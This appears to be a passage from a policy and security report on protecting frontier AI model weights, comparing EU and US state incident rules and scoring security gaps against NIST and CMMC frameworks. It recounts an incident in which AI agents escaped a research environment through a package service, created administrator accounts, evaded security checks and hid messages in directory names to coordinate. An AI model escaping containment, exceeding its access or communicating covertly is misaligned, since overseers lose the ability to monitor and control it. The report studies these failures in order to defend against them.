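A company that signs the Code has to name the attackers its security is meant to stop. These must include insiders and outside groups, and the Code defines the outside groups almost exactly as RAND defines the criminal groups in OC3. Insiders include AI models that try to copy themselves out of the company's systems. The Code doesn't explicitly mention states, only "other expected threat actors", so a company has some freedom to decide whether to prepare for attacks by states.

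The Code then lists measures, many of them familiar from RAND's lower and middle levels:

- a register of every device and location that stores the weights, and alerts if someone copies them to a device the company doesn't manage
- encryption of at least 256 bits in storage and transit, with decrypted weights held only in temporary memory
- a check at least every six months of which people and programs may use the weights
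- security reviews of the software that reaches the weights, and measures such as limits on its output
- background checks for people who could gain access, including contractors
- isolation around models, and checks of training data for tampering
- a security team that monitors for intrusions, and frequent tests in which specialists try to break in

A company may replace any of these measures with another that achieves the same aim. The Code requires confidential computing only "as appropriate", sets no figure for output limits, and doesn't list approval by two people. It requires regular outside reviews only if the company's own expertise is inadequate. A developer could therefore follow the Code and fall well short of SL3, even though both are aimed at the same class of attacker. The security duties also don't apply to a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download.

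The American laws set no minimum level of security. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, a large developer's framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders or outsiders, and how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has nearly the same list but requires the description to be "in detail". None of the three lists mentions research knowledge or customer data.

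A company can be fined for breaking its own published framework, which gives its promises legal force but also gives it a reason to promise less. Outsiders may also have trouble judging those promises, because companies are allowed to black out passages to protect trade secrets or their own cybersecurity. They have to explain in general terms what they removed and keep the full text for five years.

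The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) adds an audit requirement. A large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can read unredacted documents, but the developer may require that this happen on its premises and may forbid notes or copies. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted version of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

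The auditor has to assess the company's internal controls and whether it has substantially complied with the law's rules on frameworks. This should expose a company that doesn't do what it says, but not necessarily one that follows a weak plan, because the law doesn't specify which attackers the plan has to stop.

### Incidents, deadlines and penalties

The three American laws use the same definition of a "critical safety incident". It covers four kinds of event:

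- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changing or copying them, if this results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

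The European list is broader and has different deadlines for different kinds of harm. The deadlines in the table come from the Code, while the Act itself only requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay".

| Rules | Event | First report due | Recipient | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Yes |
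| EU | Serious cybersecurity breach, including copying of weights | 5 days | Same | Yes |
| EU | Death | 10 days | Same | Yes |
| EU | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days | Same | Yes |
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | Yes |
| New York | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | No, from 1 January 2027 |
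| Illinois | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | No, from 1 January 2027 |
| All three states | Critical safety incident with imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | A suitable police or public safety authority | California only |

The reporting deadlines start running at different moments. In Europe, the time starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. In California, it starts with the discovery of the incident. In New York, the 72 hours can start either when the company decides that an incident has occurred or when it knows enough to reasonably believe so. The second trigger keeps a company from postponing the deadline by putting off the decision. Illinois uses only the second trigger.

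European companies have had to follow the Act's rules for these models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027. California's law took effect on 1 January 2026. As of December 2026, developers do not yet have to report to New York or Illinois. From January 2027, large developers must also file a disclosure statement in both states, naming their owners and, in New York, people the authorities can contact. Illinois's requirements for published frameworks and audits start in 2028.

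Maximum fines differ widely. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and Carahsoft, a technology distributor, gives the same figures for Illinois. New York's original bill would have allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

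For a company with billions in revenue, the American fines are small compared with the commercial damage that news of a theft could do. They may still matter if a violation leads to a public lawsuit. Only large developers face these penalties in California and New York, although smaller frontier developers must also report incidents.

### A theft with no injury

Suppose a large developer discovers at 9 a.m. on Monday 7 December 2026 that someone has copied the weights of one of its models, although nobody has been hurt. The company operates in all four places, sells the model in Europe and has signed the Code.

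| What the company learns | EU | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 December: someone has copied the weights | Report by 12 December | No report | No report | No report |
| 7 December: customers' personal data went too | Report to the data protection authority by 10 December | Notify customers by 6 January | Notify customers by 6 January | Notify customers without unreasonable delay |
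| 1 March 2027: someone has used the stolen model to seriously injure a person | Report by 16 March, or 11 March if the person died | Report by 16 March | Report by 4 March | Report by 4 March |

In Europe, the first report has to cover the dates, the harm, the chain of events as far as the company knows it, the model involved and the response so far. The analysis of causes can come later. The company has to send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, then a final report within 60 days.

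Even the European duty to report stolen weights is open to some doubt. The Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as death, serious harm to health or property, or disruption of critical infrastructure, and the Code states that the Act's definitions prevail over its own wording. A company could therefore argue that copying the weights isn't a serious incident until it has caused such harm. But the Code sets a five-day reporting deadline for the copying of weights, which would make little sense if copying alone never counted. The theft might also qualify as serious harm to property.

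Official guidance hasn't settled the question. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the points the Code leaves open. The Commission has published a form for these reports, but its draft guidance on serious incidents covers only a separate duty for high-risk AI systems, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*. A cautious company would report within five days.

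In the three states, the theft stays unreported because nobody has been injured. New York's law would not have required a report even if it had been in force. According to the National Law Review, an earlier version listed theft, unauthorised access and escape of model weights among the reportable incidents. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the final version adopted some of California's key definitions.

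The injury condition also weakens the 24-hour rule, which applies when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A theft of weights becomes a critical safety incident only after someone has been hurt, so on a literal reading a company doesn't have to give the emergency warning until then. A company that believed lives were at risk would probably warn the police anyway, but the law should not depend on that.

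It may also be impossible to show that an injury resulted from the theft, since the developer can't see what anyone does with stolen weights. If somebody used the stolen model to plan an attack, investigators might never find out which model it was. The reporting duty would then never arise, even though the law was written to address that kind of harm.

The theft could be reportable without an injury only if the company's own model deceived the monitoring software and then copied the weights, which might count as the fourth kind of incident. The company would have to judge whether this showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, and the laws give no test for that. In the Hugging Face incident, agents evaded automated security checks at both companies. It is arguable whether a hacking test was also "designed to elicit" deception of OpenAI.

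SB 53 defines incidents more widely in its whistleblower section, where a theft of weights also counts if it causes damage to or loss of property. That definition only helps decide which employees are protected, namely those who deal with the risk of such incidents. The drafters could have used it for the reporting rules too, but it doesn't require companies to report anything.

The law protects customer data more strictly than model weights. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, the company also has to tell the people affected without undue delay. California and New York require companies to notify affected residents within 30 days. These state laws cover only certain kinds of data, such as a name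 with a social security number or an account name with its password, so they may not cover a stolen conversation. A developer that lost both a password database and its best model might have to tell Californians only about the passwords.

### Models that never leave the company

OpenAI has said that the Hugging Face attack was driven mainly by an internal research model that it had never put on the market. The Next Web pointed out that the duties in Article 55 apply only once a model is on the market, so Europe's reporting rules may not have covered this one. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model supports this reading, because it excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market", as quoted in the European Union's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*.

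One possible reply is that the same article requires companies to assess and reduce risks from the "development" of these models as well as from their sale and use. The Code goes further and applies both its security and its reporting commitments "along the entire model lifecycle", including development before a model goes on the market. Weights are often most sensitive before a model's release, so rules that ignored this period would leave out much of the risk.

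The reply works best for a model that the company later sells, because its development is then part of a product's history and the Code's lifecycle wording makes sense. It is much weaker for a model that never goes on sale. The article's reference to development applies to models that meet the Act's definition, and a pure research model apparently doesn't. The Code can't extend the law to such models, because the Act's definitions prevail. For now, the claim that there is a gap seems right, though no court appears to have ruled on it.

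The gap may be smaller in practice. The "main driver" may not have been the only model involved, and the duties would apply to any other that was already on sale in Europe. Under the Code, a model also includes its most advanced versions and versions with few or no safeguards, so a company couldn't easily avoid the duties by saying that the agents ran on an unguarded test version of a commercial product. It is less clear whether a much more capable successor would count as a version of the old model or as a new one.

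The American laws handle internal models better. They apply to any model above the computing threshold, whether or not it is for sale, and expressly cover the developer's own use. Each state's report form includes a question about whether the incident was linked to internal use. Large developers must also send the authorities summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from such use, normally every three months.

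The four sets of rules still leave one important case uncovered, the theft of an unreleased research model. If the thief in the example had copied one of these instead of a commercial model, Europe might not require a report because the model was never on the market, and the states would not require one because nobody was injured. A company could therefore have the least duty to report the theft of its most advanced model.

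### The Medicare portal case

The Australian government heard of one incident almost three months after it happened. The incident, on 18 June 2026, involved access to the online portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI became aware of it in August but did not tell the government until 10 September. On 6 October, the company acknowledged the incident before a parliamentary hearing.

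The government therefore learned of the access after 84 days. OpenAI found out at some point in August, 44 to 74 days after the access, and passed the information on 10 to 40 days later. Reporting deadlines can shorten only the second period, because they start when a company becomes aware of an incident. A 72-hour deadline would have required notice by 3 September at the latest. California's 15-day deadline might not have made a difference if OpenAI found out in the last few days of August.

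A reporting deadline also helps only if it covers the event and the report goes to the right recipient. If the access injured nobody, it would probably not have been a critical safety incident under any of the state laws. Even if it had been, OpenAI would have reported to an office in Sacramento, Albany or Springfield. None of the four sets of AI rules requires a developer to notify the organisation whose systems its models have entered. The American authorities may pass reports on to other parts of government, but that takes time and the victim may be in another country. A rule requiring companies to warn an affected organisation as soon as they have identified it would have helped Australia more than a shorter deadline for telling a regulator.

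### How fast and how public?

Reporting speed was one of the most contentious points in the negotiations over New York's law, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*. The argument for short deadlines is that an early warning gives other people time to change stolen passwords, look for the same intruder or repair software that a stolen model might help to attack. A deadline also gives staff a reason to bring bad news to their managers. A legal deadline might have made it harder for OpenAI's staff to treat the early signs of the Hugging Face incident as routine.

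Opponents can reply that companies know very little about an incident after 72 hours. In that time, the same people may have to stop an attack, preserve evidence and file different forms with several authorities. A hasty report may blame the wrong cause, and a company that fears missing a deadline may report every false alarm. If the authorities receive hundreds of trivial reports, they could overlook a serious one.

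These are good reasons to keep the first report short, but not to delay it for two weeks. Illinois requires only the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a brief plain description. All three states let companies correct a report later, and the European Code allows for missing information at first. The multiple forms are a burden, but a company can prepare them in advance. The states would let a future federal rule replace their own reporting requirements if it is at least as strict.

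Companies may also choose not to report incidents because they fear a report will be used against them. The European Code states that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* compares this with data-breach notices, which don't automatically lead to sanctions, but leaves open whether the principle will hold in practice. A company that expects a fine whenever it reports has less reason to look closely for incidents.

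A published incident report can help future attackers by showing how earlier ones got in, and it may reveal a flaw that other companies haven't repaired yet. A full record of an AI agent's actions could serve as working instructions. California's legislature found that making incident reports public could threaten public safety or hamper the response. All three states exempt the reports from their freedom of information laws.

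Secrecy also leaves outsiders mostly dependent on a company's own account of what happened. Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, wants the law to require companies to publish records of what their engineers asked agents to do and what the agents did. Authorities can demand documents, as Alabama's attorney general did when he subpoenaed OpenAI, but only if they already know that something has happened.

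As a compromise, the states will publish annual reports with anonymised totals. California's is due from January 2027, New York's from January 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029. The laws cover so few companies that the authorities may have to leave out most of the useful detail to avoid identifying them. An incident could also be more than a year old before the public learns of it.

Any delay in publishing an account of an incident would be better tied to the repair than to a fixed date. The European Code already has such a rule for outside researchers who test models. A company may normally delay publication of their findings for at most 30 business days, or longer in exceptional cases if publication would materially increase the risk. Under a similar rule for incidents, the authorities and affected organisations would get a confidential warning within days, and the public would get an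 account some weeks later, with technical details removed where other systems are still vulnerable.

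## Using established frameworks to find gaps

Security frameworks are published, organised sets of controls or outcomes. Companies were checking their security against them long before there were model weights to steal. A gap analysis compares what a framework requires with what a company can show it does. The general frameworks don't specifically cover agents that leave each other messages, but they do cover logins, network boundaries, logs and incident reports. A developer with gaps in these areas can't rely on its more specialised safeguards.

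### What each framework checks

| Framework | What it covers | Who assesses | What a good result proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001 | A system for managing information security, with 93 controls to choose from | An accredited certification body, every year | The company manages security methodically in the part of the business it chose to certify |
| SOC 2 Type I | The design of controls for security and, if the company wishes, for availability, confidentiality and other goals | An independent accounting firm | The design was suitable on one date |
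| SOC 2 Type II | The same, plus whether the controls worked | An independent accounting firm | The controls worked in the cases tested, usually over several months |
| NIST Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 | Outcomes in six areas: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond, recover | Usually the company itself; there is no official certificate | The company knows where it stands, if its assessment was honest |
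| NIST SP 800-53 | More than 1,000 specific controls and additions to them | For US agencies, assessors they appoint | The tested controls worked in one defined system |
| NIST SP 800-171 with CMMC | 110 requirements for contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified government information | The company, an accredited firm or the US Department of Defense, depending on the contract | The company met the requirements when assessed |
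| FedRAMP High | NIST's strictest standard selection of controls plus some additions, for cloud services | An independent assessor, followed by government review | One cloud service met the controls and remains under review |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A system for managing the risks and effects of AI | An accredited certification body, every year | The company governs its AI work methodically |

Business customers often ask for ISO/IEC 27001 or SOC 2. Both let the company choose much of what is assessed. A developer could certify its chatbot service and leave out the research cluster where it keeps unreleased weights, so a customer needs to check the scope to know what the certificate covers. A SOC 2 report contains an auditor's opinion and, for Type II, the tests that failed, which can be more useful than the opinion.

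SP 800-53 is much more specific. NIST publishes three standard selections of its controls, called baselines, for systems whose failure would have a low, moderate or high impact. The High baseline has 370 controls, according to myctrl.tools' *NIST SP 800-53 Revision 5*. SP 800-171 is a shorter list for contractors, and CMMC (Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification) is the Defense Department's programme for checking that they follow it. SP 800-171 protects confidentiality, so a company could meet all 110 requirements and still be unable to restore a sabotaged model.

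RAND ties SL3 to SP 800-171 and SL4 to FedRAMP High. A developer that fails an item in SP 800-171 may therefore be unable to keep out criminal groups and insiders, while a failure that appears only under FedRAMP High matters mostly against states. Some failures are more serious because RAND requires the missing measure at a lower level. For example, it calls for a second login step for staff with sensitive access at SL1, so a developer without one may be open to amateurs. Passing SP 800-171 doesn't prove that a developer meets SL3, which also requires measures that SP 800-171 lacks, such as keeping researchers from copying weights.

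ISO/IEC 42001 mainly concerns how a company governs AI and considers its effects on people, although its name may suggest that it certifies AI security. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman et al., 2025) offers similar guidance to developers of large models, based on another NIST framework, and covers protecting weights alongside misuse, discrimination and loss of control. A company can follow both documents well and still have basic security weaknesses, such as weak passwords.

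### NIST's unfinished work on AI

NIST is adapting both SP 800-53 and the Cybersecurity Framework to AI, but had finished neither adaptation by late 2026. The SP 800-53 project will produce overlays, the same format as the SL5 Task Force's draft. NIST plans overlays for generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI development. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* (2025), the project page, explains that NIST renamed the project in October after an executive order of 29 September 2026 required US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

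In a January 2026 outline, NIST (2026) planned to publish drafts of a general volume and a predictive AI volume by June. When NIST updated the project page on 20 October, the page still listed only that outline and a 2025 concept paper. The volumes for developers and agents, which matter most to an AI developer, come last in the planned order. NIST hopes to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources.

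The outline does contain a useful rule about identities. It suggests giving each training pipeline, model-serving system and monitoring agent its own identity, and limiting each account to particular datasets, models and computing resources. Two of its assumptions fit frontier developers less well:

- It assumes that AI systems belong in the Moderate category, which under US government rules means that a failure would do "serious" harm. The High category is for "severe or catastrophic" harm, a better description of losing a model that can find unknown flaws in important software. NIST says it will revisit this assumption.
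- It suggests that data theft may do less harm during development and training, because ordinary IT measures may prevent it there. The break-in at Hugging Face started from a research environment where such measures had failed. The outline is for companies that use predictive AI, so the developers' volume may take a different view.

The other project applies the Cybersecurity Framework to AI. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) published a preliminary draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, on 16 December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026. It covers the security of AI systems, attacks that use AI, and defence with AI. NIST calls such a document a community profile and has made others for manufacturing, finance and telecommunications. It planned a fuller draft for 2026 and held three working sessions in April and May, but in November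 the project page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments". The profile may help a company notice that it has forgotten a whole topic. It will be less useful for proving that a particular control works, because the framework lists outcomes without prescribing how to achieve them.

A developer that can't wait could start from the High baseline and add its own controls for weights and agents. A developer that expects state attackers could look at the *SL5 Control Catalog*. It starts from the US military's rules for cloud services that hold secret data and has an option for treating AI as an insider threat.

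### A gap analysis step by step

The US Department of Defense (DoD, 2020) has published detailed rules for assessing its contractors against SP 800-171. Several of these rules are useful to any company, and the steps below draw on them.

1. Set the scope. The company lists the systems that hold weights, then everything that could give someone access to them. That includes the login server, backups, test environments, suppliers' accounts and the services that supply software packages. DoD requires a written plan that describes the systems, their boundaries and their connections. Without one, its assessors can't complete the assessment.
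2. Choose the baseline. A company worried about criminal groups might start with SP 800-171, and one worried about states with FedRAMP High. It should then add whatever the baseline lacks, such as egress limits, before anyone sees the results. Otherwise there is a temptation to add only controls that the company already has.
3. Collect evidence. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *CMMC Scoring Methodology*, assessors may not accept drafts, working papers or policies that nobody has approved. DoD's examples of suitable evidence include recent scan results, inventories of systems and a demonstration of the login.
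4. Test each control. The assessor reads the documents, asks staff what they actually do, and tries to break the rule. DoD gives a score "Low" confidence if the company assessed itself, "Medium" if trained government staff reviewed its written plan, and "High" if they also checked evidence or watched demonstrations.
5. Rate the gap. The rating should reflect which attackers could use the weakness and what they could reach. People who run the system need a chance to correct mistakes, and DoD gives contractors 14 business days to respond to its findings.
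6. Assign an owner and a date. A named person needs both the authority and the budget to close the gap. A plan earns no credit by itself. DoD gives the example of a company that has introduced a second login step for 75 per cent of the planned accounts and counts the requirement as unmet.
7. Retest. Somebody who didn't do the repair should try the original attack and several variations.

What happened after OpenAI's first repair in July 2026 shows why the variations matter. According to the timeline in OpenAI's report, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt package service failed on 6 July. Agents were on the internet again about 35 hours later, although the failed attempts could easily have looked like proof that the repair had worked.

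DoD lets its main contractors use the same method to assess their subcontractors. An AI developer could use it to assess the companies that test its unreleased models.

### Scoring an invented developer

DoD's method starts at 110 points, one for each requirement in the second revision of SP 800-171. It subtracts five points for an unmet requirement that could lead to significant exploitation of the network or a large loss of data, three if the effect is specific and confined, and one if the effect is limited or indirect. Partial credit is available only for encryption and multifactor login, which requires users to prove their identity in at least two ways, such as with a password and a hardware key.

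Forty-two requirements always cost five points, 14 cost three and 51 cost one. The two exceptions cost up to five each, and the written security plan has no value because the assessment can't proceed without it. The lowest possible score is therefore

110 − (42 × 5 + 14 × 3 + 51 × 1 + 2 × 5) = −203.

Suppose an invented AI developer, Larkfield, assesses the research cluster that holds its weights. It treats the weights as the information that SP 800-171 is meant to protect, and it finds eight gaps:

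| Requirement | Finding at Larkfield | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5.3 Use multifactor login | Everyone logs in with only a password | 5 |
| 3.13.6 Block network traffic unless someone has allowed it | Research machines can connect to any address | 5 |
| 3.1.5 Apply least privilege | Most researchers have administrator rights | 3 |
| 3.6.3 Test the incident response | The company has never held a rehearsal | 1 |
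| 3.1.9 Show privacy and security notices | The login page has none | 1 |
| 3.8.4 Mark storage media | Drives have no labels | 1 |
| 3.3.3 Review which events the company logs | Nobody has recorded a review | 1 |
| 3.4.4 Analyse the security effects of changes | Engineers discuss them but write nothing down | 1 |

Larkfield loses 18 points and scores 92. The last four gaps are mainly paperwork and account for four of those points, while the missing login control accounts for five. If Larkfield fixed only those four gaps, it would score 96, but anyone with a stolen password could still log in. If it fixed only the login control, it would score 97. Requiring a second login step just for administrators and people working remotely would raise the score to 94, because DoD would then subtract three points instead of five.

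Larkfield would fail CMMC with its score of 92, on a scale from −203 to 110. A company can pass provisionally with 88 points while it closes its remaining gaps, but nearly all of those gaps must be worth only one point, and too many of Larkfield's are worth more. For its own planning, Larkfield should consider the weakest attacker who could use each gap. The password-only login might let in an amateur who buys a stolen password, which is more urgent than anything Larkfield could learn from its total score.

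The point values also fit an AI developer imperfectly. Suppose another company has multifactor login but fails six requirements worth one point each: controlling where sensitive information flows, separating duties, preventing unintended transfers through shared systems, rehearsing incident response, training staff to recognise insider threats, and protecting backups. It would score 104, while a company whose only gap was multifactor login would score 105. For a developer worried about insiders and its own agents, the six gaps together are probably more dangerous. DoD chose its values for contractors' networks, and it deducts five points for failing to approve wireless connections but only one for failing to separate duties. A developer should keep the official score for comparison and also rate its gaps by their effect on its own assets.

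A company can have a perfect score and still have weaknesses. DoD counts an "isolated enduring exception" as implemented if the company describes it in its security plan, and gives "a unique laboratory environment" as an example. A research cluster might seem to qualify. DoD also counts temporary faults as implemented, with no time limit, while the company is making progress on fixing them. Both rules are reasonable for a factory with one old machine, but at an AI developer the exception could be the system that holds the weights, so anyone who relies on the score should also ask for the list of exceptions.

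### The OpenAI incident against SP 800-53

The published facts about the break-in at Hugging Face allow a rough test of SP 800-53. OpenAI did not have to follow the catalogue, so the question is what a diligent assessor would have found by using it before July. A number in brackets after a control's name marks an enhancement, an optional addition to that control.

| What happened | Relevant control | NIST baselines that include it | Would an assessor have caught it? |
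|---|---|---|---|
| Many research workloads used the same credential | AC-6, least privilege | Moderate, High | Probably |
| The same | AC-2(9), restrictions on shared accounts | None | Only if OpenAI had added the control |
| Agents reached the internet through the package service | SC-7, boundary protection | All three | The open route, probably; the unknown software flaws, no |
| Agents created administrator accounts | AC-2(4), automatic records of account changes | Moderate, High | Missing records, yes; the accounts, only with good timing |
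| Staff let the run continue after an alert | IR-4, incident handling | All three | Perhaps, with a realistic exercise |
| A team's sighting did not reach the responsible leaders | IR-6, incident reporting | All three | Perhaps, by interviewing researchers |
| Agents put messages in directory names | SC-31, covert channel analysis | None | Only if OpenAI had added the control |

The shared credential was part of the design, so an assessor should have found it quickly, but might not have recognized the danger. OpenAI's timeline calls it a "reader" credential, which sounds harmless, yet agents used it to build their message board without exploiting any flaw. An assessor might have moved on after reading the name, although trying to save a file with the credential would have revealed the problem. The earliest file OpenAI knows an agent left there dates from 20 April 2026, about five weeks before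 an internal team noticed such activity.

myctrl.tools shows no baseline mark next to AC-2(9), the enhancement specifically about shared accounts. A company could therefore implement NIST's whole High baseline without it. FedRAMP adds this enhancement to NIST's selection, so a FedRAMP assessment would have asked about shared accounts more directly. In any case, SP 800-53's version of least privilege applies to programs as well as people, which gave an assessor enough reason to object.

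OpenAI had blocked direct internet access for the machines where the agents ran, and an assessor using a checklist might have passed the network boundary on that basis. But the boundary also included the package service, which had to fetch software from outside. On 8 July agents used the service to open a public bug-tracking page, which suggests that it could reach addresses it didn't need for its job. An assessor could have found this by asking where the service was allowed to connect. An ordinary assessment would not have found the unknown flaws that let agents misuse the service, but limiting it to a short list of permitted addresses would have made those flaws less useful.

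NIST's enhancement for preventing the removal of data, SC-7(10), includes regular tests. It isn't in the Moderate baseline, although NIST's outline proposes it for predictive AI systems. These tests would have been the most direct way for an assessor to check whether anything could get out of OpenAI's research environment.

Authentication on the rebuilt service also needed closer checking. On 9 July the service issued year-long access tokens to callers that hadn't identified themselves. Agents then tried to use these tokens to gain administrator rights, but failed. All of NIST's baselines require an organisation to decide what people can do without logging in, so a thorough retest of the repair might have exposed the problem with the tokens.

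The agents' administrator accounts went unnoticed for nine days. A control that records new accounts helps only if someone reads the records or the system raises an alarm. An assessor in May could have checked for such records, but the agents' accounts didn't exist yet.

For the alert on 27 June, OpenAI could have shown an assessor a monitoring tool, an investigation and a decision by on-call staff. Many auditors would accept that as evidence of a working process, because IR-4 doesn't specify when a company has to stop a hacking test. A rehearsal with the same facts might have revealed that staff had no clear rule for when to stop one. The sighting in May raises a similar problem with IR-6, which requires staff to report suspected incidents within a time the organisation chooses. A research team may not think of an agent's odd behaviour as a security incident, so an assessor would have had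 to talk to researchers as well as the security department.

### Hidden messages and the missing control

The clearest omission from the baselines is SC-31, covert channel analysis. A covert channel is a way of passing information through something that wasn't meant to carry it. After the rebuild in July, OpenAI's agents created directories on the package service and wrote messages in the directories' names. Other agents read the messages by listing the directories.

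SC-31 requires an organisation to identify likely covert channels and estimate how much information each could carry. According to CSF Tools' *SC-31*, the control is not in NIST's Low, Moderate or High baselines, or in the versions for industrial equipment. SP 800-171 requires organisations to prevent unintended information transfers through shared resources, a requirement worth one point in DoD's scoring method. However, NIST's explanation of the matching control in SP 800-53 explicitly excludes covert channels.

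Leaving SC-31 out of the standard selections is sensible because the analysis takes specialists a long time and few ordinary companies have programs that try to communicate covertly. According to the control's guidance, reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 SC-31 Mappings*, the analysis is worthwhile where information might cross between security domains without permission, for example in systems that hold export-controlled information and connect to outside networks. An AI developer's test environment is now arguably another example.

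A developer can do a modest version of this analysis by listing every service that more than one agent run can write to and read from, including caches, logs and error pages, and estimating the capacity of each. If an agent can create one directory a second with 200 characters in its name, the channel carries 200 bytes a second, or about 17 megabytes a day. At that rate, a one-terabyte model would take about 158 years to transfer, but a stolen password would take less than a second. The developer could reasonably decide that this channel is no threat to the weights and still close it to stop agents from working together.

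Even a full analysis might have missed the directory names, since almost any shared system can carry a message. Separate copies of the package service for each run would cost more to run but would be more reliable, because agents in different runs would have had nowhere to leave the notes.

### Why a good result can mislead

The easiest way for a company to get a good result from a framework assessment is to narrow its scope. A company that includes only its production servers may pass honestly while its research cluster has no protection. Shared services make the boundary hard to draw, because a package service may look like routine infrastructure but provide a route out of the network. The scope should cover the possible routes to the model weights, including those that pass through other departments or companies.

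Auditors also look at samples. If ten of a company's 1,000 accounts have dangerous permissions and an auditor picks 25 accounts at random, the auditor has about a 78 per cent chance of missing all ten. Sampling works well for estimating how common a fault is, but it can easily miss a rare fault, and an attacker may need only one. For settings that a program can read, such as permissions and login rules, a developer should have a program check every account every day and let the auditor test that program.

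The evidence also goes out of date quickly. DoD expected to assess contractors every three years unless a program's importance or a change in security called for a different schedule, but OpenAI rebuilt its package service in less than a day. The company warned in its August report that gaps often arise from several apparently unrelated changes over days or weeks. An accurate certificate from January may therefore be a poor guide to a company's security in June.

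Assessing items one by one can also miss dangerous combinations. OpenAI found that its agents combined flaws, credentials and permissions into routes that "may not be apparent when individual weaknesses are assessed separately". For example, one department might rate a shared credential as a moderate fault, while another accepts broad outside connections as an exception. Together, these could let an agent leave the network. A framework can't easily score such routes, so a team of skilled attackers should try to connect the individual findings.

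Many controls are designed for human users. Companies can't run a background check on an AI agent or deter it with the threat of dismissal, and an agent running overnight can't use a hardware key. The wording of the frameworks can cover agents even when the evidence usually collected for compliance does not. For example, SP 800-171 requires companies to identify "processes acting on behalf of users", which includes agents, but an auditor may ask only for a list of employees. Developers should include agents in every account review.

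Finally, a company may pursue a higher score instead of better security. Larkfield could gain four points in an afternoon by writing notices, labels and records, while adding a second login step might take months and gain only one point. A manager with a deadline might choose the paperwork. A company can reduce this temptation by reporting its most serious open gap next to the total score.

### Do certified companies suffer fewer breaches?

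The evidence isn't strong enough to put a number on the benefit. The UK government has reported that organisations certified under Cyber Essentials, its scheme of basic technical controls, make far fewer claims on their cyber insurance than others. But careful companies are more likely to seek a certificate, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the controls. The scheme is also aimed at common, unsophisticated attacks, so it provides little evidence about how a certified AI developer would fare against a spy agency.

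Counting reported breaches can make certification look less effective than it is. Imagine 100 certified companies, ten of which suffer a breach, and 100 uncertified ones, 15 of which do. If the certified companies have better monitoring, they might discover eight of their ten breaches, while the others discover only six of their 15. The certified group would then appear less secure even though it had fewer breaches. A good study would compare similar companies before and after certification and allow for changes in detection. Even that wouldn't work well for frontier AI developers because there are so few of them.

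A breach at a certified company shows that certification doesn't guarantee security, but it doesn't show how many other breaches the same standard prevented. The American retailer Target, for example, had been certified under the payment card industry's security standard shortly before thieves took data on about 40 million cards in 2013. Critics of compliance often cite such cases to argue that audits are only for show, but individual breaches aren't enough to support that conclusion.

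The critics have a better argument about staff time. Security staff who spend months collecting screenshots for an auditor have less time to look for intruders, which matters most for small teams. Automated checks reduce this work, since the same program can find faults every day and produce the auditor's evidence. A developer can also reuse evidence across frameworks, which overlap heavily on subjects such as logins and logs.

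Frameworks can be useful as a minimum standard even if they don't stop every attacker. People who build complicated systems forget simple things, and a list written by outsiders makes the dull ones harder to skip. The OpenAI incident supports this view, because standard controls cover several of the weaknesses behind it. OpenAI wrote afterwards that least privilege, separation of systems and strong authentication "remain as vital as ever".

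A reasonable minimum for a frontier developer would be an independent assessment against SP 800-171 or a stricter baseline. The assessment would cover the research systems and find no open gap worth five points, and the developer would publish a description of its scope. The developer would then need the controls that the baselines leave out, starting with separate identities for agents, tests of whether data can leave its systems, and a check for hidden channels. Between audits, it should pay a separate team to try to break in, and judge that team by the routes it finds.

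## What companies promise and what outsiders find

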